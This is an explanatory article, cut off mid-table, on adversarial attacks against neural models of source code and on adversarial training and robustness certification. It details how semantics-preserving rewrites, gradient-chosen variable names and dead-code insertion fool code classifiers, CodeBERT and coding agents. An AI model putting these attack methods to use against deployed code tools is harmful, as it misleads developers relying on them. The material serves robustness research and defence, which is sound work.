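# Adversarial training and robustness certification for models of source code

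## What does it mean for a model of source code to be robust?

A model of source code is a neural network that takes all or part of a computer program and produces an output such as a function name, a variable's type, a bug warning for a line, or more code. The model is robust if its answer stays correct when somebody rewrites the program without changing what the correct answer is. Many models are not robust, and renaming a single variable or adding a statement that doesn't affect the program's result can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Researchers began working on the problem in earnest in 2019 and 2020 and have since tried several remedies. Adversarial training exposes the model during training to the most damaging rewrites its trainers can find. Other methods let the model decline to answer or remove names from its input. Robustness certification tries to prove, for a given program,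 that no rewrite within a stated set can change the model's answer.

### What the models read and what they predict

The simplest input is a sequence of tokens, the words and symbols of the program text in order. *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues, 2020) uses the example line `if (x > 0) y = false`, whose tokens are `if`, `(`, `x`, `>` and so on. An abstract syntax tree also records the grammatical structure. In the tree for this line, the node for the conditional has one branch for the comparison of `x` with `0` and another for the assignment to `y`, and the names and constants are at the leaves. Some models take paths between leaves of this tree as input, and others take graphs. *Adversarial Robustness for Code* (Bielik and Vechev, 2020) starts from the tree and adds edges that link uses of the same variable and connect each return statement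 to its function. All of these forms contain identifiers, the names chosen by the programmer, so none of them makes a model insensitive to renaming.

Models of source code differ more in their tasks than in their inputs. A model may name a method from its body, infer types in a language such as JavaScript where programmers need not write them down, flag defects, decide whether two fragments do the same thing (clone detection), translate between languages, or generate code from a request. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 robustness studies from 2019 to September 2024. Most (62.2%) tested encoder models, which turn a program into a numerical summary for a classifier to use. The most common subject was CodeBERT, a network pre-trained on code and English together. Only 26.7% tested decoder-only models, the design behind today's coding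 assistants. Renaming appeared in 86.5% of the studies, and inserting dead code, meaning code that never runs or has no effect, in 64.5%. The evidence on robustness is therefore weighted towards classifiers, renaming and dead code.

### A failure on a short program

In an example from Ramakrishnan and colleagues, the network code2seq, which predicts a method's name from its body, correctly named a short Java method `indexOfTarget`. After they added statements that print log messages while the method runs, it predicted `search`.

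That answer is at least close to the right one, unlike the errors that Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019) produced in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*. The related network code2vec gave the label `sort` to a Java method that sorts an array, with 98.54% probability. Renaming the variable `array` to `ttypes` changed the label to `contains`, with 99.97% probability. Keeping the original names and adding one unused declaration, `int upperhexdigits;`, changed it to `escape`, with 100% probability. The model assigned higher probability to both wrong labels than to the right one, so a user could not have detected the errors from its confidence alone.

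A wrong method name is a nuisance, but other wrong predictions can introduce bugs. In another example, the model had to fill a gap in a C# program with the right field. Renaming a local variable in a different method led the model to pick a field of the correct type but the wrong meaning, so the program still compiled but contained a bug.

More recent systems show the same weakness to varying degrees. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) asked language models to predict what small Python functions return. When they replaced the variable names with common but irrelevant ones, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99.24% to 75.75%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell only to 98.37%. However, a longer prompt alone lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy on the unmodified benchmark to about 76%, so something about the original benchmark and prompt may have inflated its original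 score. In *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found smaller losses for coding agents, which work through a whole repository over many steps. The share of issues resolved fell by up to 6.7 percentage points, and the losses were statistically significant in 6 of 16 combinations of model, agent software and benchmark.

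### Which rewrites are allowed

For models of source code, researchers require an adversarial change to preserve the program's behaviour, however visible the change is. Adversarial examples were first studied in images, where an attacker changes pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and an image that looks the same should keep the same label. This standard does not carry over to code, because tokens are discrete and anyone reading the program can see that one has changed. The size of a change is also a poor guide to its effect on meaning. Replacing `>` with `>=` alters one symbol and may break the program, while renaming every variable alters most lines without changing what the program does.

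Mahmud and colleagues define two repositories as equivalent if, on every possible input, they return the same value or raise the same exception, produce the same externally observable effects, and either both halt or both run forever. A semantics-preserving transformation is a rewrite rule that produces code equivalent to the original wherever it applies. The logging example is borderline by this standard because printed messages are an observable effect, though Ramakrishnan and colleagues count inserted print statements as semantics-preserving. The example still holds because the correct name for the method did not change.

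Bielik and Vechev call changes of this wider kind label-preserving, meaning that the program's behavior may change but the correct answer to the task does not. Their task is type inference, so they may replace `2` with `7`, `"get"` with `"load"`, or `true` with `false`, because the new value has the same type as the old one. They may also add a parameter to a function. Whether a change is label-preserving depends on the task. For example, replacing `2` with `7` would be invalid in a test of whether a model can predict the program's output.

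If a rewrite accidentally changes the correct answer, the attack has not exposed a fault in the model, and such mistakes are easy to make. Mahmud and colleagues give several examples. Swapping the operands of `a + b` is harmless for numbers but can change the result for strings. A rewritten loop that calls Python's built-in `next` may instead reach a function of the same name defined in the project. Some programs inspect their own structure as they run, so even adding an unused method can change what they do. The team applied each of its 14 transformations throughout three projects with about 43,000 tests. No test outcome changed, which they describe as evidence, not proof, that the transformations preserve behavior. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025) reports successfully reusing 16 of 39 published transformations. Some of the failures came from errors in edge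 cases, and others from differences in language or setting.

### Average risk and worst-case risk

Ordinary training looks for a model that does well on average:

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\big[\,L(w,x,y)\,\big]$$

Here $w$ stands for the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The pair $(x,y)$ is a program and its correct answer, drawn from a distribution $D$ of programs like those the model will meet. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the distribution. Robust training replaces the loss on each program with the loss on its worst rewrite:

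$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\Big[\,\max_{q\in Q}\, L(w,q(x),y)\,\Big]$$

Here $Q$ is the set of allowed rewrites, and $q(x)$ is the program after the rewrite $q$. The answer $y$ is the same for every $q$ because a rewrite must not change the correct answer. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the trainer solves the outer minimization. A model can do well when $Q$ contains only renamings and badly when $Q$ also allows dead code, so a claim of robustness has a definite meaning only for a specified $Q$.

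An evaluator can estimate the first average from a sample of test programs. The maximum in the second is much harder to compute, because with a vocabulary of 10,000 names, a function with three parameters has roughly a trillion renamings, even without changes to its structure. In practice, evaluators approximate the maximum with a search algorithm, such as the k-adversary of Ramakrishnan and colleagues, which chains k transformations from a fixed list. Adversarial training repeats this kind of search as the weights change. Data augmentation, which adds rewritten programs to the training set, need not involve any maximum, so *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) treats the two as separate defences.

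### What the attacker knows

How well an attacker can search depends on what they can see. A white-box attacker has access to the model and can compute gradients, which show how the loss would respond to a small change in the input. A name can't change by a small amount, but the attacker can still use the gradient to rank candidate replacements by how much harm each is likely to do, then try the most promising. Yefet and colleagues used this method in non-targeted attacks, which aim for any wrong prediction, and succeeded in up to 94% of cases. Their targeted attacks, which aim for a specific wrong prediction, succeeded in up to 89%.

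A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs. Yang and colleagues distinguish attackers who receive confidence scores, and can therefore tell whether a rewrite is bringing them closer to success, from those who receive only the final answer. A third kind of attacker searches for rewrites that fool a substitute model, without querying the target model during the search, and hopes they fool the target too. Keeping a model secret is therefore weak protection, and Yefet and colleagues point out that an attacker can train the substitute on the target's own answers. White-box access may be unrealistic for a commercial system, but it is a more demanding test, because a defence that holds only against attackers without gradients may only make successful rewrites hard to find, without eliminating them.

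### Counting successes and failures

Suppose a model labels ten test programs and gets eight right. An attacker then tries a set of rewrites on each program. For three of the eight, at least one rewrite makes the model give a wrong answer. The model still labels the other five correctly under every rewrite the attacker tried.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 8 of 10 programs | 80% |
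| Robust accuracy | 5 of 10 programs | 50% |
| Attack success rate, among programs first answered correctly | 3 of 8 | 37.5% |
| Attack success rate, among all programs | 3 of 10 | 30% |

The last two rows describe the same attack on the same model. Asgari and colleagues found more than 60 metric labels in their 45 studies, including several names for attack success rate, so a reader has to check the denominator before comparing two papers. Some authors prefer a relative drop. For code translation, *SoK* (2025), a study of security problems in AI coding tools, uses one minus the ratio of the robust pass rate to the ordinary pass rate, which is again 37.5% for these ten programs.

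Accuracy on a rewritten test set can overstate robust accuracy, because answers that the rewrite repairs offset answers that it breaks. Suppose a model is right on eight of ten programs. If a single rewrite broke three correct answers and repaired the two wrong ones, accuracy would fall only from 80% to 70%, although the model was right both times on only half the programs. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) studies models that write checkable statements about hardware designs. Renaming identifiers raised the average accuracy of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite by 9.8 points, even though the model lost 19.5% of the answers it had previously got right. Adding extra parentheses, which did not change the logic, made the model lose 27.0% of those answers.

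Robustness figures are harder to interpret when a model can decline to answer or when its results vary between runs. Bielik and Vechev let their model abstain and count abstention as a success when they measure robustness. A model that never answered would then be perfectly robust, so their robustness figures make sense only alongside the model's accuracy and the share of programs it answers. A coding agent may solve a task on one run and fail on the next even when the code hasn't been rewritten. Mahmud and colleagues therefore ran each agent repeatedly on both the original and the rewritten code and compared success rates.

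### Failed attacks and proofs

The five programs survived one particular search. Another attacker might break two more, which would lower the robust accuracy to 30% with no change in the model. A stronger attack can only remove programs from the list, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, which is the share of programs that the model gets right under every rewrite in $Q$. This assumes that the rewrites are legitimate, since a faulty transformation can make a model look worse than it is. The measured figure also depends on how the attack chooses its rewrites. When Ramakrishnan and colleagues inserted a print statement into programs, code2seq lost 3.8 points of F1 (a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall) if the content was random and 10.2 points if they used gradients to choose it.

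In image recognition, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) showed in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that accuracy under attack can be a very loose upper bound on robustness. One published defence had kept 75% accuracy under the attack used to evaluate it, but kept less than 10% under their stronger attack. Another fell from 75% to zero. An adversarially trained model started lower, at 47%, but had no comparable drop. They attribute these drops to some defences hiding adversarial examples from a given search method without removing them, a property they call obscurity.

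A certificate is a proof that no rewrite in $Q$ changes the model's answer on a given program, so certification gives a lower bound on true robust accuracy. If a verifier certifies three of the ten programs, and the model's answers on those three are correct, then true robust accuracy is at least 30%. With the attack's upper bound of 50%, this places it between 30% and 50% and leaves two programs undecided. In *SoK*, a survey of certification for neural networks in general, Li, Xie and Li (2020) stress that a failure to certify does not show that the model is vulnerable, since the proof method may be too coarse. Some methods always settle the question, but the computation they need grows too fast for them to handle networks of ordinary size.

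Some certificates are deterministic, and others hold with a stated probability, such as 99.9%. Randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over the model's predictions on many randomly altered copies of the input, gives probabilistic certificates. Either way, the guarantee covers only $Q$. A certificate for up to three renamed identifiers holds against any attack that renames three or fewer, including attacks not yet devised, but it does not cover adding a single print statement.

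## How is a model trained against the worst rewrite of each program?

The most direct way to harden a model is to attack it, keep the programs that fooled it, and train a new copy with those programs and their correct answers added to the training set. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models*, tried this on two networks that read a C or C++ program and decide which of 104 programming problems it solves. Their attack, the Metropolis-Hastings Modifier (MHM), only renames identifiers. At each step it picks a declared name at random, picks a random replacement that the program doesn't already declare, and checks the model's confidence in the correct answer before and after the change. It keeps the new name with probability

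$$\alpha=\min\Big\{1,\ \frac{1-p'}{1-p}\Big\}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave the correct answer before the renaming and $p'$ the probability afterwards. A renaming that lowers the model's confidence always survives. One that raises it from 80% to 90% survives half the time, so the search can back out of a dead end.

Zhang and colleagues ran MHM on 1,000 test programs that each network had classified correctly. It fooled an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the program token by token, on 71.3% of them, and ASTNN, a network that reads syntax trees, on 92.1%. They then made 2,000 adversarial examples from training programs, added them to the 38,924 originals, and retrained both networks from scratch. A new round of attacks fooled the LSTM on 46.4% of programs and ASTNN on 54.7%. Accuracy on unmodified programs rose from 92.9% to 94.0% for the LSTM and fell from 98.2%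 to 98.1% for ASTNN.

One of their examples suggests why such a small addition helped. A program contained the variable `sushu`, romanized Chinese for "prime number". That name is a strong hint about which problem the program solves, and changing it to `maxindex` made the network give a wrong answer. Training on programs with misleading names weakens the association between name and answer, so the network has to rely more on the rest of the code.

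About half the attacks still worked, though. The stored examples exploit the old network's weak points. The retrained network has different weights and may have different weak points, and MHM searches the retrained network for them. Zhang and colleagues tried adding between 1,000 and 3,000 examples and found that adding more made the networks harder to fool but eventually reduced their accuracy.

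Min-max adversarial training repeats the attack as the model's weights change, instead of reusing old adversarial examples. Yefet and colleagues trained the method-naming network code2vec this way, using each original program together with a version perturbed by one step of their attack. Under a non-targeted renaming attack, the share of correct labels that survived rose from 6.0% to 68.8%. When they instead trained the network normally and finished with a single pass over adversarial versions, only 13.6% survived. That final pass also left out the original programs, so repeating the attack throughout training may not explain the whole difference.

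Continuous adversarial training took about three times as long as ordinary training. It also lowered F1 to 95.0 on test programs that the undefended network labelled perfectly.

### An attacker with a list of transformations

Yefet and colleagues defended against an attacker who changes or adds one variable name. Ramakrishnan and colleagues, in work that they first released in 2020 and published in 2022, wanted to train against an attacker with more options. They write a transformation as a function $t(r,x)$, where $x$ is the program and $r$ is a parameter such as the new name for a variable. A k-adversary picks $k$ transformations from a fixed list, with repeats allowed, and a parameter for each. The rewritten program is

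$$q(x)=t_k(r_k,\ \dots\ t_2(r_2,\ t_1(r_1,x))\dots).$$

Ramakrishnan and colleagues list eight transformations, so there are $8^5=32{,}768$ sequences of length five, even before counting the choices of names. They also proved that the general problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input. Their proof starts from the PSPACE-complete problem of deciding whether there is a string that every finite automaton in a given list accepts. A finite automaton is a simple machine that reads a string one letter at a time, moves between a fixed set of states, and accepts the string if it finishes in certain states.

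The proof turns this into an attack on a program. The program has one variable per machine, which holds the machine's current state. A transformation takes a letter as its parameter and updates every variable to the state its machine would enter after reading that letter. Choosing a sequence of parameters is therefore equivalent to choosing a string, and a second transformation that does nothing allows shorter strings. The loss is 1 if every variable holds an accepting state and 0 otherwise. The adversary can reach a loss of 1 exactly when some string makes all the machines accept, so a fast method for finding the worst rewrite would also solve the automata problem quickly.

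The result concerns the worst case over all possible transformations and loss functions. Its proof uses a transformation that changes the values in the program, which an ordinary semantics-preserving rewrite would not do, and a loss that doesn't come from a trained network. The result rules out an efficient general algorithm unless PSPACE problems can be solved efficiently. It doesn't show how hard the search is for a particular network and these eight transformations, where the obstacle is the number of candidates.

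### Sketches with holes

Ramakrishnan and colleagues make the search manageable by separating the choice of transformations from the choice of names. Take their example line:

`if (x > 0) y = false`

A transformation that renames both variables needs two new names. If the attacker applies it without supplying them, the result is a program sketch, whose structure is settled but which has holes where the names should go:

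`if (□1 > 0) □2 = false`

This one sketch stands for every possible renaming of the two variables. In the experiments, the networks had an input vocabulary of 15,000 tokens, which allows about 225 million renamings, although some tokens would not be legal names. The k-adversary works through the sketches one at a time:

1. Take a sequence of $k$ transformations and apply it to the program without parameters, which gives a sketch.
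2. Fill the holes with the names or strings that appear to raise the loss most.
3. Compute the model's loss on the completed program, and keep that program if the loss is higher than any found so far.
4. Repeat for the next sequence, and return the program with the highest loss.

Step 1 is plain enumeration. Step 2 can't be, because trying every name in every hole would bring back the original problem.

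### Choosing a name by gradient

For step 2, Ramakrishnan and colleagues adapted the gradient ranking from Yefet and colleagues' attack. A network normally looks up a token by its position in the vocabulary. Positions are whole numbers, so the loss has no gradient with respect to them. The method therefore represents each token as a one-hot vector, a list of numbers with a 1 for the token in use and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. These numbers can vary continuously, so the attacker can compute how the loss would change if a little weight moved from the current token to any other.

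The attacker first puts a temporary placeholder in each hole. Writing $z[s]$ for the sketch with its placeholders and $v$ for the one-hot vector of one of them, the update is

$$v'=v+\eta\,\nabla_v L(w,z[s],y),\qquad r=\arg\max v'$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The first formula moves $v$ in the direction that increases the loss fastest. The result is no longer a valid token, because it has some weight on many names at once, so the second formula picks the name with the largest entry. All real names start at zero, so the winner is the one with the largest gradient.

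Suppose the vocabulary contains only `count`, `done` and `flag`, with invented gradients of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 for the first hole and 0.1, 0.7 and 0.6 for the second. Choosing the name with the largest gradient for each hole separately would put `done` in both, and the line would become `if (done > 0) done = false`. This merges two variables into one and changes what the program does, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues require different holes to receive different names. If the second hole takes its next-best name, the adversary returns `if (done > 0) flag = false`. When a variable appears in several places, the method averages the gradients from all of them before choosing a name.

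The gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but replacing a name is not a small change, so the chosen name is only an informed guess at the worst one. It is still much better than a random guess. When Yefet and colleagues gave random and gradient-guided renaming the same number of attempts against code2vec, the model kept 34.1% of its correct labels under random renaming and 6.0% under gradient-guided renaming.

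The table lists the eight transformations of Ramakrishnan and colleagues, with the F1 points a normally trained network lost on a Java dataset when they filled each transformation's hole at random and when they filled it by gradient. The seq2seq network reads the program as a sequence of word fragments and had an F1 of 37.8 before any transformation. The code2seq network reads paths through the syntax tree and had an F1 of 41.4.

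| Transformation | What it does | seq2seq, random / gradient | code2seq, random / gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add dead code | Adds `if (false) { int □ = 0; }` at the start or end | 4.0 / 7.7 | 1.4 / 2.9 |
| Insert print statement | Prints the string `"□"` at the start or end | 2.7 / 6.1 | 3.8 / 10.2 |
| Wrap in try/catch | Encloses the method in a handler that passes on any exception, which it names `□` | 2.5 / 9.4 | 1.4 / 7.8 |
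| Rename field | Renames one field that the method uses | 2.3 / 5.4 | 2.0 / 2.0 |
| Rename parameter | Renames one parameter | 0.3 / 3.0 | 0.3 / 4.7 |
| Rename local variable | Renames one local variable | 0.3 / 2.2 | 0.0 / 2.5 |
| Replace true or false | Writes, for example, `("□" == "□")` for `true` | 0.0 / 0.7 | 0.2 / 0.5 |
| Unroll while loop | Writes out one step of a loop, with no hole | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.4 / 0.4 |

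Renaming a parameter or local variable at random did almost no harm, but a name chosen to mislead the model lowered its score by several points. The most damaging transformations mostly added text to the program, which let the attacker insert a misleading word.

### Putting the attacker inside the training loop

Running the full k-adversary on every program at every training step would be far too slow, because the number of transformation sequences grows exponentially with $k$. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore train with $k=1$, which leaves eight sketches per program. A second difficulty is that the transformations operate on syntax trees, while the networks take word fragments or sampled tree paths as input. Each training step would have to call an outside program-analysis tool, transform the tree, and convert the result back.

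They avoid this by generating all the sketches before training starts. If $S_x$ is the stored set of sketches for program $x$, the training objective becomes

$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{z\in S_x,\ r} L(w,z[r],y)\Big]$$

and only the names in the holes remain to be chosen while the network trains. The stored sketches never go out of date, because the transformations don't depend on the network's weights. The best names do depend on the weights, so the trainer has to keep recomputing them.

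The trainer takes two more shortcuts that depart from the formula. It recomputes the names once per pass through the data for seq2seq and once every two passes for code2seq, so the names are often somewhat out of date. It also chooses one sketch for each small batch of programs, the one that gives the highest total loss, instead of the worst sketch for each program. For example, if a print statement raises the total loss the most, every program in the batch gets a print statement, even one that is more sensitive to a renamed parameter.

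Adversarial training often lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues also train on the original programs. They minimise $0.4\,L+0.6\,L_{\text{adv}}$, where $L$ is the loss on the original program and $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss on the rewritten one. They chose the weight of 0.4 by trying several values.

### Exposure to rewrites and the search for the worst one

The experiments used method naming, with two Java datasets and two Python datasets. From each dataset Ramakrishnan and colleagues drew 150,000 methods for training and 20,000 for testing, because adversarial training on the full sets, which had between about 408,000 and 694,000 training methods, would have taken too much time and storage. They trained each of the two architectures in four ways:

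- Normal training uses only the original programs.
- Data augmentation adds a copy of each program with one randomly chosen transformation, and gives the copy the same weight as the original.
- Adversarial training with random filling puts random names or strings in the holes.
- Adversarial training with gradient filling is the full method.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues describe random filling as the same procedure, except that the content of the hole is chosen at random. The procedure therefore still compares losses between sketches, and the network still trains on the most damaging of the eight transformations for each batch.

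To test the models, they attacked every test program with a gradient 1-adversary, which tries all eight transformations and keeps the one with the highest loss. These are the results for seq2seq on the Python part of CodeSearchNet, a collection of code from GitHub:

| Training | Clean F1 | F1 under attack | Share of F1 lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 28.9 | 16.2 | 44% |
| Data augmentation | 29.8 | 20.9 | 30% |
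| Adversarial, random filling | 36.6 | 29.8 | 19% |
| Adversarial, gradient filling | 36.2 | 32.2 | 11% |

Augmenting the training data with rewritten programs improved performance under attack by 4.7 points. Training on the worst sketch with random names instead added 8.9 points, and choosing the names by gradient added another 2.4. By this count, the switch from augmentation to the worst sketch produced more than half of the total gain of 16 points.

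But that step changed more than the choice of sketch. The rewritten programs also received a larger weight in the loss, and the network could see several different rewrites of a program during training, which may not have been true under augmentation. Clean F1 rose by 6.8 points at the same step, so most of the improvement under attack came from the model getting better at naming methods in general. The gap between clean and attacked F1 shrank by 3.8 points with augmentation, by 2.1 with the worst sketch, and by 2.8 with gradient filling. The search for bad names therefore reduced the model's sensitivity to rewriting more than its 2.4-point gain under attack suggests.

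The rise in clean F1 is surprising because the mixed loss was only meant to prevent a fall. With the full method, seq2seq gained between 2.9 and 7.5 points on all four datasets. For code2seq, the change was between −0.1 and +2.2 points. The seq2seq network may have been overfitting its reduced training set, with the rewrites acting as extra data, but the experiments don't isolate the cause. In the published version, Ramakrishnan and colleagues also found that robust models did better on code from sources outside their training data, which fits that explanation. They found no clear advantage on a different programming language.

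The other datasets show that the size of each contribution depends on the data and the network. The table gives F1 under the same attack:

| Network and dataset | Normal | Augmentation | Random filling | Gradient filling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seq2seq, java-small | 23.3 | 27.8 | 27.5 | 32.0 |
| seq2seq, CodeSearchNet Java | 17.2 | 21.4 | 30.1 | 32.8 |
| seq2seq, CodeSearchNet Python | 16.2 | 20.9 | 29.8 | 32.2 |
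| seq2seq, Py150 (Python) | 22.0 | 24.0 | 33.4 | 37.1 |
| code2seq, java-small | 24.6 | 23.4 | 28.1 | 31.6 |
| code2seq, CodeSearchNet Java | 19.6 | 19.7 | 23.5 | 27.5 |
| code2seq, CodeSearchNet Python | 21.0 | 20.8 | 22.5 | 23.8 |
| code2seq, Py150 (Python) | 23.7 | 24.4 | 26.6 | 29.5 |

On java-small, training seq2seq on the worst sketch with random names worked no better than augmentation. Augmentation did not help code2seq on any dataset. Gradient filling gave the most consistent gains, beating random filling in all eight rows by 1.3 to 4.5 points.

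Training with gradient filling helps specifically against attackers who also choose names carefully. When the attacker filled the holes at random, seq2seq on CodeSearchNet Python scored 33.3 after training with random filling and 33.5 after training with gradient filling. Someone who expects only accidental variation in code, such as a colleague's different naming habits, would gain little from gradient filling.

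The baseline's poor results also don't apply to every form of augmentation, because it made only one random change to each program. Dong and Hu (2023) tested 25 augmentation methods on four code-classification problems with four network architectures, and found that some methods made models both more accurate and more robust.

### The weaker gains of code2seq

The full method raised F1 under attack by an average of about 14 points (74%) for seq2seq and about 6 points (27%) for code2seq across the four datasets. Before any defence, code2seq had higher clean scores than seq2seq but was just as vulnerable. After adversarial training, seq2seq scored higher than code2seq under attack on every dataset, though by only 0.4 points on java-small.

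Ramakrishnan and colleagues conjecture that the syntax-tree paths are responsible, because one transformation can alter many paths at once. For example, the tree for `if (x > 0) y = false` has four leaves, `x`, `0`, `y` and `false`, and therefore six paths between pairs of leaves. Renaming `x` would change three of the six paths in a path-based network's input, but only one of the nine tokens in a sequence model's input.

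They did not test the conjecture, and their measurements only partly support it. Renaming a parameter by gradient hurt code2seq more than seq2seq, by 4.7 points against 3.0. But renaming a field hurt code2seq less than seq2seq, by 2.0 points against 5.4, and adding dead code also hurt it less. A better test would keep the network fixed and vary only the form of the input.

### From one change to five

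To test whether training with $k=1$ also protects against several changes, Ramakrishnan and colleagues attacked the same models with sequences of five transformations, filling all the holes by gradient. For seq2seq on CodeSearchNet Java, the normally trained model's F1 fell from 32.3 to 9.8, while that of the model trained against single changes with gradient filling fell only from 37.8 to 29.7. Under the five-change attack, the model trained with augmentation scored 15.6 and the one trained with random filling scored 25.1, so the advantage of gradient filling over random filling grew from 2.7 points against one change to 4.6 against five.

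The gains for code2seq were again smaller. On the same dataset, adversarial training raised its F1 under the five-step attack from 12.1 to 22.0, just over half its clean score of 40.6.

Trying all 32,768 sequences in the five-step attack on 20,000 test programs was infeasible, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues sampled ten. To check how much this mattered, they sampled more for the adversarially trained seq2seq model on CodeSearchNet Java. Its F1 fell from 29.7 with ten sequences to 28.5 with twenty and 27.4 with fifty, so the added damage per ten sequences shrank. Fifty sequences are still only about 0.15% of the total, and random sampling could have missed any rare combinations that do much more harm. An attacker who built the sequence step by step, keeping whichever change hurt the model most, might find them.

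The attack's search for names was also limited. It took one gradient step for each hole, as in training, whereas Yefet and colleagues' attack on code2vec could take two steps and follow the two best names at each.

The gradient-trained model was the most robust in all but one of the 2020 comparisons. The exception was a random five-step attack on seq2seq for java-small, where augmentation scored 31.7 and the gradient-trained model scored 31.3. In the published version, Ramakrishnan and colleagues report that robust training beat augmentation in every evaluation.

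The one-step and five-step attackers both use the same eight transformations that the models were trained on. The result shows that training against single changes also helps against longer combinations of those changes. Reordering statements and replacing a `for` loop with a `while` loop are not among the eight, so robustness to them needs separate evidence.

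## How is robust training done for pre-trained code encoders, and does it cost accuracy?

The networks in the experiments above were trained from scratch. Since about 2020, researchers have more often started with a pre-trained encoder such as CodeBERT, which has already been trained on a large collection of unlabelled code, and then fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on labelled examples of one task. GraphCodeBERT, a successor, also takes as input the program's data flow, a record of which variables get their values from which others.

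Pre-training doesn't remove the weakness. *Towards Robustness of Deep Program Processing Models* (2022) introduced CARROT, a set of tools for attacking code models, measuring their robustness and retraining them. In the paper's experiments, CodeBERT reached 96.9% accuracy after fine-tuning on the 104-problem classification task that Zhang and colleagues used. On a second task, predicting whether a submitted program would pass its tests or fail in one of three ways, it scored an F1 of 76.2. Random renaming cut these scores by an average of 61.6%, and random dead code cut them by 25.1%. CARROT measures robustness as the share of programs on which all its attacks fail, which was below 6% for CodeBERT on the second task.

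### Attacking real programs at an affordable cost

CARROT's renaming attack uses gradients to shortlist names and then tests the shortlist on the model. A network represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers that it looks up in a table. Writing $e(s)$ for the embedding of the current name $s$ and $e(t)$ for that of a possible replacement $t$, the attack gives each replacement the score

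$$S(t,s)=\frac{e(t)-e(s)}{\lVert e(t)-e(s)\rVert}\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial e(s)}.$$

The score is high when the move from $s$ to $t$ is in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The attack runs the model on the highest-scoring candidates, keeps the one that most reduces the probability of the correct answer, and repeats until the model makes a mistake or the budget runs out. It inserts and deletes dead code such as `while(false);` at random, because inserting a statement has no gradient.

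Testing candidates makes the attack stronger than a single gradient step, but also slower. CARROT's attack took an average of 10.4 seconds per program against the syntax-tree network ASTNN. At that rate, attacking all 41,581 training programs once would take about 120 hours, not counting training. CARROT therefore attacks a random sample of the training programs, adds the results to the training set, and periodically replaces them with new examples made against the current network. For problem classification, it used 4,000 examples, half made by renaming and half by inserting dead code.

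This retraining raised the LSTM's measured robustness on problem classification from 1.4% to 19.4%. Across two networks and two tasks, robustness rose to 5.3 times its earlier level on average. Because the starting levels were so low, even a large multiple can leave most programs open to attack, as it did for the LSTM. CARROT's retraining results cover only the LSTM and ASTNN, so they don't show how well the method would work on CodeBERT.

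### Perturbing embeddings instead of names

Li, Wu and Zhao (2022), in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Comprehension*, avoided the search over names altogether. Their method, SPACE, leaves the program text alone and shifts the embeddings of its identifiers. Embeddings are continuous, so the trainer can follow the gradient directly. For each small batch of programs, SPACE works as follows:

1. Give each identifier a perturbation $\delta_i$, initially zero.
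2. Add $\delta_i$ to the embedding of identifier $i$ everywhere it occurs, and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to both the network's weights and the perturbations, and store the gradient for the weights.
4. Move each perturbation in the direction that raises the loss:
$$\delta_i\leftarrow\Pi_\epsilon\!\left(\delta_i+\eta\,\frac{\nabla_{\delta_i}L}{\lVert\nabla_{\delta_i}L\rVert}\right).$$
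5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, three times in all, then average the stored gradients and update the weights once.

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ shrinks any perturbation longer than a limit $\epsilon$. The perturbations start at zero, so the first of the three rounds uses the unmodified program, and a third of each update is ordinary training.

SPACE restricts its perturbation in two ways to make it resemble a renaming. It never shifts keywords, because the network might treat a shifted `while` as a different instruction. It also gives every occurrence of an identifier the same shift, since a valid renaming gives them all the same new name.

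The shifted embedding usually corresponds to no name. The table has one embedding for each word fragment in the vocabulary, and a gradient step from the embedding of `count` almost always ends somewhere between these, at values that no identifier would produce. CARROT's developers gave this as a reason not to use such steps in an attack, which must produce a program that compiles. It is less of a problem in training, because the network can learn from an embedding that matches no real name.

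Training on shifted embeddings instead of renamed code weakens the link between training and the threat. If the limit $\epsilon$ were large enough to include the embeddings of all permitted names, the worst shift would be at least as damaging as the worst renaming. SPACE makes much smaller shifts. For defect detection, Li and colleagues used a step size of 0.0005, so the network never trained on a shift longer than 0.001. This trains the network to be less sensitive to small changes around each name's embedding, but only experiments can show whether it helps when an attacker switches to a different name.

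Li and colleagues tested this with GraphCodeBERT on defect detection, the task of judging whether a C function from a project such as the Linux kernel is defective. Their attacks included MHM and ALERT. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) introduced ALERT, which is designed to choose variable names that look natural to people. It hides a variable name, uses a language model to suggest names that would fit, and searches for the most damaging combination. The table gives attack success rates as shares of the programs that the model classified correctly before the attack.

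| Training | Clean accuracy | MHM success | ALERT success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 64.06% | 55.17% | 76.95% |
| Augmentation with rewritten programs | 63.47% | 56.24% | 75.91% |
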